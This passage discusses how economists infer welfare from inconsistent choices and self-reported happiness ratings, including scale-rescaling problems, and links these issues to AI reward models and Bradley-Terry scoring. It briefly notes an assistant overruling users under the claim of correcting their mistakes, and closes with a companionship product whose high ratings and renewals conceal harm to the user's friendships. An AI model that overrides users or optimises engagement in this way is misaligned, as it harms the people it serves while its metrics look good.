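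Analysts could still disagree about which of the workers' choices to count. Suppose a worker is choosing a snack to be delivered late in the afternoon a week later, and picks an apple when asked after lunch but a Mars bar when asked in the late afternoon. One analyst might exclude the late-afternoon choice on the grounds that hunger distorted it, and conclude that the worker prefers the apple. Another might exclude the after-lunch choice because people who have just eaten forget what hunger is like, and conclude the opposite. Bernheim and Rangel describe a similar dispute about choices that people make in advance and then reverse, and say that the pattern of choices can't resolve it.

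Bernheim later proposed a stricter test. An analyst may discard a choice only if the person misunderstood the options, given the information they had, and would otherwise have chosen something else. Sugden discusses two of Bernheim's examples in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*. In one, Norma picks a yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas. It contains pears, and if she had looked, she would have picked the red box, which contains apples. Her mistake is as clear as the one in the household's choice of tariff.

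In the other example, an investment turns $100 into $200 over ten years, a return of about 7.2% a year. Norma values it differently depending on whether she hears the final sum or the annual rate. If she doesn't understand compound interest, Bernheim and his colleagues treat the value she gives after hearing the final sum as correct. Sugden objects that the two descriptions are like two languages, and neither is more correct than the other. He also doubts that people with no training in finance decide by working out a final sum and then discounting it.

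His objection would be weak if Norma said she expected the investment to be worth $172, because that is false. But the researchers tested whether people understood compound interest, not what they believed about a particular investment.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, report that there is still no consensus on how to infer welfare from such choices, and argue that theorists should be explicit about the values they rely on. That would at least let people see who had decided to discount some of their choices.

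### The same division in AI methods

These economists were writing about welfare and public policy, and did not make the comparison with AI themselves. But some AI methods have the same structure as the doctor's model. Evans and colleagues, for example, attributed a walker's behaviour to a taste for certain meals and a bias towards the present, and treated the taste as what the walker wanted.

An AI system could explain the mug answers in at least two ways. It could suppose that the mug is worth $3.12 to the person and that they exaggerate losses by a factor of about 2.3, or that the mug is worth $7.12 to them and that they count things they don't yet own at only 44% of their value. Both models predict $3.12 when the person is choosing and $7.12 when they are selling. If somebody offered $5 for the mug, an assistant using the first model would accept and one using the second would refuse.

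Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone can't show which of these models is right, though evidence about how the person decides might help. If Infante and colleagues are right, there may be no true preference to recover, because the person may not value the mug at any particular price until a situation makes them think about gaining or losing it.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use for purified preferences. A model of unemployment might need every job seeker to have one home, so an economist has to assign one address to anyone who has two homes or none. This makes the data fit the model, but it doesn't show where those people really live. Similarly, a doctor could use the corrected utilities as a practical way to reach a decision, and an AI developer could use a reward function in this way. But the developer could not then say that the assistant was correcting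 a mistake whenever it overruled the user.

### Valuing opportunity instead of preferences

Sugden would rather stop looking for true preferences and judge policies by the opportunities they give people. He thinks it is in a person's interest to have more options, even if they choose among them inconsistently. In his analogy, a financial adviser can tell a 30-year-old choosing a pension that a larger one is better without knowing whether the saver will eventually want a world cruise or prefer to leave the money to stray dogs. Sugden addresses his advice to citizens, who can decide what they want governments to do for them, and not to a planner who decides what would be good for them.

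In the mug experiment, this would mean letting people keep the mug or sell it at any price they accept, without deciding what it is worth to them. The proposal works less well for people who want fewer options, such as a smoker who would like the local shop to stop selling cigarettes. Sugden concedes that he has said relatively little about people who know they lack self-control, and that he may have been too quick to doubt that many such people exist.

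His proposal also does not help the cafeteria decide where to put the cake, because Joe has the same options whichever dish is at the front. Some dish has to go there, just as an app that lists restaurants has to put one first.

Thoma accepts much of Sugden's case against the inner rational agent but thinks he gives up on ranking options too soon. She thinks options should be ranked by how far they satisfy the underlying desires from which people construct their preferences, such as desires about taste, health and cost. If Joe chooses the same way in every situation, his desires probably determine how the options rank. If his choice depends on the display, his desires may be too vague to determine a ranking. The gaps in Bernheim and Rangel's ranking would then reflect real vagueness in Joe's desires, and no better method could fill them.

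Sugden replies that the underlying desires may depend on the situation too. Joe may care more about his health while looking in the mirror. Kahneman observed that things seem more important while we are thinking about them, and this also affects how people judge their own happiness.

Sugden is probably right about some desires, but Thoma doesn't need them to have the same strength in every situation. If Joe always cares at least a little about both health and taste, a stale cake that is less healthy and less tasty than the fruit is worse for him whatever he is thinking about. An app could safely rank the fruit above the stale cake, but it would have no basis for ranking the fruit against a fresh cake that he would enjoy more.

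## Whether welfare can be read from choices or from self-reports

Joe's choices in the cafeteria don't show whether the fruit or the fresh cake is better for him. We could instead ask him to rate his mood after each lunch, or his satisfaction with his life at the end of each month. We might then learn about his welfare, meaning how well his life is going for him, without having to decide which of his choices were mistakes.

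Governments already collect ratings like these, which measure what economists call subjective well-being. Britain's statistics office asks hundreds of thousands of people to rate their happiness and life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and the Treasury's guidance on judging policies draws on such measures.

### What the ratings are meant to measure

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What they assume |
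|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | People judge their life as a whole, all things considered | People have an overall judgement of their life, or can form one when asked |
| Felt happiness | People report how happy they feel, or have felt over the past week | People can notice, remember and report how strong their feelings are |
| Experienced utility | Researchers add up a person's feelings from moment to moment | Feelings at different moments lie on one scale, so that adding them makes sense |

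Kahneman distinguished experienced utility, which is what people feel, from decision utility, which is what their choices reveal. Of the three measures, experienced utility needs the strongest assumption, that ratings are proportional to the intensity of feeling. Suppose a walk gives Joe two hours at 4 out of 10 and a film gives him one hour at 8. Multiplying each rating by the hours gives a total of 8 for both. But if the feeling he rates at 8 is three times as intense as the one he rates at 4, the film gave him more experienced utility.

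Anyone who averages ratings over many people makes a similar assumption. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* sets out two conditions for taking the ratings at face value. People must use the scale linearly, so that every step stands for the same change in feeling, and consistently, so that a 7 means the same for different people and at different times. Feelings may have no upper limit, but the scale stops at 10, so people have to find some way to fit their feelings onto it.

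### Choosing one thing and expecting to be happier with another

If people always chose what they expected to make them happiest, it would matter less whether we studied their choices or their feelings. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether people do so in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, using 2,699 participants: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One question offered a job paying $80,000 with 7.5 hours' sleep a night, or a similar job paying $140,000 with six hours' sleep. Most participants said both which option they would choose and which they expected would make them happier or more satisfied.

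The two answers matched 83% of the time on average. The students' answers, leaving out those who expected to be equally happy either way, show how much this depended on the choice:

| Choice | Answers matched | Most common mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95% | Happier with the apple, would choose the orange (3%) |
| Going home for Thanksgiving or saving the fare | 83% | Happier going home, would save the money (12%) |
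| More sleep or more income | 75% | Happier with more sleep, would take the income (23%) |
| A selective college or a more sociable one | 75% | Happier at the sociable college, would choose the selective one (22%) |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 62% | Happier following the passion, would choose the career (35%) |

The students also said which option would be better for 11 other aspects of life. Their own happiness was by far the best predictor of what they would choose. The next best were a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. Across all the choices, adding the 11 aspects to happiness raised the share of variation explained from 38% to only 41%. For the choice between a passion and a career, it rose from 24% to 37%. Happiness is therefore a good stand-in for preference when someone is choosing fruit, but a much poorer one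 for the decisions where advice would matter most.

The choices were hypothetical, and people may be wrong about what would make them happy. Asking everyone both questions may also have encouraged people to answer them differently. The average gap between the share who would choose an option and the share who expected to be happier with it was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and still 7.4 when different people answered each.

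Economists and psychologists disagree about what the mismatches mean. An economist would say that a student who gives up a passion for a career probably cares about something besides happiness. Some psychologists would say that the student is making a mistake, because people tend to give too much weight to things like salary when they choose, and too little to how they will feel. When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students, only 7% said that any mismatches in their answers were mistakes, though 23% thought they would regret them. That favours the economists, but in 28% of cases the option that participants said they would choose wasn't the one they would want themselves to choose.

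The mismatches also affect how economists price things that nobody sells. Suppose aircraft noise lowers people's life satisfaction by 0.2 points and an extra £1,000 a year raises it by 0.1. An economist might conclude that living with the noise is as bad as losing £2,000 a year. But in all seven scenarios that involved money, people were more likely to choose the money than to expect it to make them happier. If they also give money more weight when they choose where to live, they may put up with the noise for much less than £2,000 a year.

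### How rescaling can reverse an average

Even if happiness were all that mattered, comparing two groups' average happiness would be harder than it looks. In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2016) examine surveys in which people describe themselves as "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Each answer covers a range of levels of happiness. To estimate a group's average, researchers usually assume that happiness follows a bell curve and find the mean and spread that best fit the answers.

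The answers only put people in order, however, so any rescaling that keeps the order fits them equally well. One such rescaling replaces each person's happiness X with the exponential of X. If X follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures spread, the new average is

average of exp(X) = exp(μ + σ²/2)

The new mean depends on both the old mean and the spread. Suppose group A has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

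| | Group A | Group B | Group that is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the original scale | 0 | 0.2 | B |
| Average after rescaling | 1.65 | 1.38 | A |
| Median on the original scale | 0 | 0.2 | B |
| Median after rescaling | 1.00 | 1.22 | B |

The rescaling keeps everyone in the same order, but it stretches the top of the scale and squeezes the bottom. Group A has more people at both extremes. About 11% of A are above 1.2 on the original scale and about 21% are below −0.8, compared with 2% of group B at each end. After the rescaling, A's happiest people therefore raise its average more, and its unhappiest people lower it less.

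A weaker rescaling would also work. If we multiply X by a constant c before taking the exponential, A moves ahead once c is greater than about 0.53. When the group with the higher average also has the larger spread, a different rescaling, which stretches the bottom of the scale, reverses the order. Bond and Lang prove that if two groups' happiness follows the same kind of curve but with different spreads, some rescaling reverses the order of their averages. In large samples the estimated spreads are almost never exactly equal.

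The argument holds even if everyone uses the scale in the same way and reports their feelings accurately. Bond and Lang (2019) report that they could reverse standard results in nine areas of happiness research by rescaling happiness in ways they consider plausible.

One reply is to compare medians, because the person in the middle stays in the middle however we stretch the scale. In the example, B's median is higher on both scales. But medians can't answer many questions about welfare. A treatment that relieved the misery of the unhappiest fifth of a population, without lifting any of them past the middle, would leave the median unchanged.

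### Whether people space the numbers evenly

Bond and Lang treat every rescaling of the ratings as equally defensible given the data. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that ratings may come close to exact quantities without reaching them, so economists shouldn't simply ask whether they give exact quantities or only an order. The practical issue is then how uneven the steps between ratings would have to be to overturn a result, and whether people's steps are that uneven.

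Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, begin with results that changing the gaps between the numbers on a rating scale cannot reverse. If unemployment reduces the share of people who rate their life at 1 or more, the share who rate it at 2 or more, and so on up to 10, then it lowers the average rating however far apart we place the numbers. They found this pattern in more than half a million German survey answers.

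Bond and Lang could still reverse the result by assuming that, among people who give the same rating, the unemployed are happier than the rest. Kaiser and Vendrik call this highly speculative, since nothing in the answers suggests it. Response times might provide some evidence, because people tend to decide faster when their feelings are far from the boundary between two answers. Somebody who says "very happy" at once is probably further above the boundary than somebody who hesitates.

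When respacing a scale could reverse a result, the respacing often has to be extreme. In Kaiser and Vendrik's simplest analysis of income, each step on the scale would have to be about 24 times as large as the one below it before higher incomes appeared to make people less satisfied. Results from three-point scales are easier to reverse. In American data, average happiness fell slightly as the country grew richer. The fall would become a rise if the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" were less than about 0.47 times the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy". By comparing these answers with ratings on a ten-point scale, Kaiser and Vendrik estimate the true figure at about 0.62, not far above that threshold. However, no respacing of the three answers could make the rise statistically significant.

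Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, collected more direct evidence. For the version they released in June 2026, they asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then position the numbers along a line, to show how far apart they had taken them to be. The researchers scored each person's unevenness like this:

unevenness = standard deviation of the gaps / largest standard deviation the gaps could have

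Evenly spaced numbers score 0, and a line on which a single gap takes up all the space scores 1. Among people who passed attention and comprehension checks, the average score was 0.174, after the researchers allowed for people who didn't make the effort to move the sliders far enough. Other methods gave similar results, including one in which people rated their own height or weight on a scale and then reported the actual figure.

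This irregularity is larger than Kaiser and Lepinteur's description of it as mild suggests. Someone would score about 0.174 if five of their ten gaps were roughly three times as large as the other five, and randomly placed sliders score about 0.3. The irregularities seem to differ largely from person to person, so they may partly cancel out in an average over thousands of people. They wouldn't cancel out when an AI system uses one user's ratings to estimate how much better that user feels this month.

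The researchers then reanalysed 73 published papers on well-being, which contained more than 28,000 estimates. They could reverse about 60% of the results if they allowed any spacing, however uneven, but only about 25% with spacings as uneven as people plausibly use. Estimates were harder to reverse if they were precise or came from natural experiments, where an outside event affects only some people.

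Even when a result keeps its direction, its size relative to other results can change a lot depending on how large we assume each step of the scale to be. Suppose losing a job moves people from 8 to 6, and a pay rise moves them from 4 to 5. If all steps are equal, losing the job does twice as much harm as the pay rise does good. If steps in the lower half of the scale are twice as large as those in the upper half, the harm and the good are equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that published trade-offs between unemployment and income are highly sensitive to such assumptions. Ratings are therefore more reliable for showing that unemployment hurts than for calculating how much money would make up for it.

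### Ratings that predict what people do next

A different reply to the sceptics is that ratings would not predict anything if people picked the numbers arbitrarily. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia for decades. They compared people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health in one year with whether they had moved house, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital by the next year.

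The lower the rating, the more likely people were to leave or to need hospital treatment. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships* reports that people who rated their job at 6 out of 7 had only a 10% chance of quitting. People also became more likely to leave when their satisfaction fell below their own usual level, so the pattern doesn't just show that restless people give low ratings.

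Kaiser and Oswald also tested whether a single rating predicts better than a set of facts about people, including their income, education, employment and number of children. The rating did better in nine of 12 comparisons, though several of the margins were narrow. For house moves in Germany, the model with the rating explained 9.1% of the variation and the model with the other facts explained 8.9%. It is still impressive that one number did as well as all those facts together.

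The relationship between ratings and later actions was also close to a straight line. Kaiser and Oswald take this as a sign that people can choose their numbers as if they had a reliable scale for their feelings, although nobody knows how they do it. But a straight line could come from two curves that cancel out. Each extra point might stand for a bigger improvement in feeling than the last, while each further improvement of the same size did less to keep people in their jobs. Bond and Lang similarly point out that school test scores predict wages, yet economists accept that the scores only rank pupils and don't show how much more one pupil knows than another.

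The findings are good evidence that ratings contain information about people's lives, but weaker evidence that ratings measure welfare. Some people may give their job a low rating because they have already decided to leave it. Economists also turned to ratings partly because choices can be a poor guide to what is good for people. If choices are unreliable, the fact that ratings predict them can't by itself show that ratings are a better guide.

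### Whether statistical tests can validate a measure of well-being

Even if the ratings reflect something in the person, as realists about latent variables think, they need not reflect well-being. Psychologists usually address this problem through construct validation. They check whether questionnaire scores fit with what they already know, for example whether similar questions receive similar answers and whether people who have just lost their jobs score lower.

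Alexandrova and Haybron, in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, accept the logic of construct validation, which is to weigh many kinds of evidence and check whether they are consistent. But they argue that researchers don't follow it properly, concentrating instead on a narrow set of statistical tests and avoiding theories of what well-being is.

Suppose a draft questionnaire has five questions about cheerfulness and one about whether people decide for themselves how to live. Answers to the last question don't correlate well with the rest, so a researcher removes it, which improves the questionnaire's scores on standard tests of consistency. This is an improvement if well-being is only a matter of feeling cheerful. But if well-being also includes living by one's own decisions, the researcher has removed the only question that measured it, and no further test on the remaining five will reveal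 the loss.

Defenders of current practice can reply that philosophers have never agreed on what well-being is, and researchers can't wait until they do. They can add that a question about life satisfaction lets people give cheerfulness, independence and everything else whatever weight they think right. Data from Benjamin and colleagues offer some support. Each of the Denver patients answered one of three versions of the question, and predicted life satisfaction conflicted with their choices in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for each of the two happiness questions.

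Researchers may also need less theory than philosophers want, since a limited theory about one group can be enough to measure how that group is doing. The blog post *Is Well-being a Number?* gives the example of refugee children travelling through Europe without their families. The children are all different, but nearly all of them need safety, food and care, so the well-being of those who lack these things is clearly very low.

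How far construct validation can answer a sceptic depends on whether evidence can change our idea of well-being. If it can, researchers may improve their theory and questionnaire together. But some philosophers think we work out what well-being is by reflection, whatever the surveys find. *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* (2023) argues that construct validation does not answer a sceptic who takes that view.

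Current practice seems good enough where every reasonable theory would lead to the same conclusion. Bond and Lang doubt happiness scales, but they see strong evidence that the American housing programme Moving to Opportunity reduced symptoms of depression, and they would rather measure such outcomes directly. Practice is weakest in cases like the one that worried Sen, where people with few opportunities have learned to want less. They may sincerely rate their lives an 8, and we can't judge whether that is enough without a theory of well-being.

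### The scale of an inferred utility

Reward models have their own version of the rescaling problem. Let u be the score a model gives to an answer, with the noise scale set to 1, and let v be the exponential of u. In terms of v, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A over B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B))

The u scores and the v scores predict exactly the same verdicts from raters. Suppose the u scores of answers from chatbots A and B are distributed like the happiness of groups A and B. Developers normally train chatbots to raise the average u score, which favours chatbot B, the steadier of the two. Averaging v instead would favour chatbot A, which gives more excellent answers and more terrible ones. The raters only compared one answer with another, so we can't tell from their verdicts which average matters.

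Developers could learn more by asking people whether they prefer a steady assistant or an erratic one. The replies would show how people feel about the risk of a bad answer, but not necessarily how much good or harm each answer does them. An assistant that serves a household also has to compare its members. If one person's scores run from −1 to 1 and another's from −5 to 5, adding them up lets the second person win nearly every disagreement, though that person may choose more consistently without caring more about the result.

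Predicting behaviour accurately doesn't settle what counts as welfare. Suppose an AI company infers that a user values companionship. It predicts from this that the user will chat every evening, rate each conversation highly and renew the subscription, and the user does all three. The company has good evidence that it has found something real about the user. But the user has also stopped calling old friends. The user may be doing well if welfare is a matter of how people feel. But if welfare includes friendships with other people, the user may be doing badly, and neither the ratings nor the renewals would show it.
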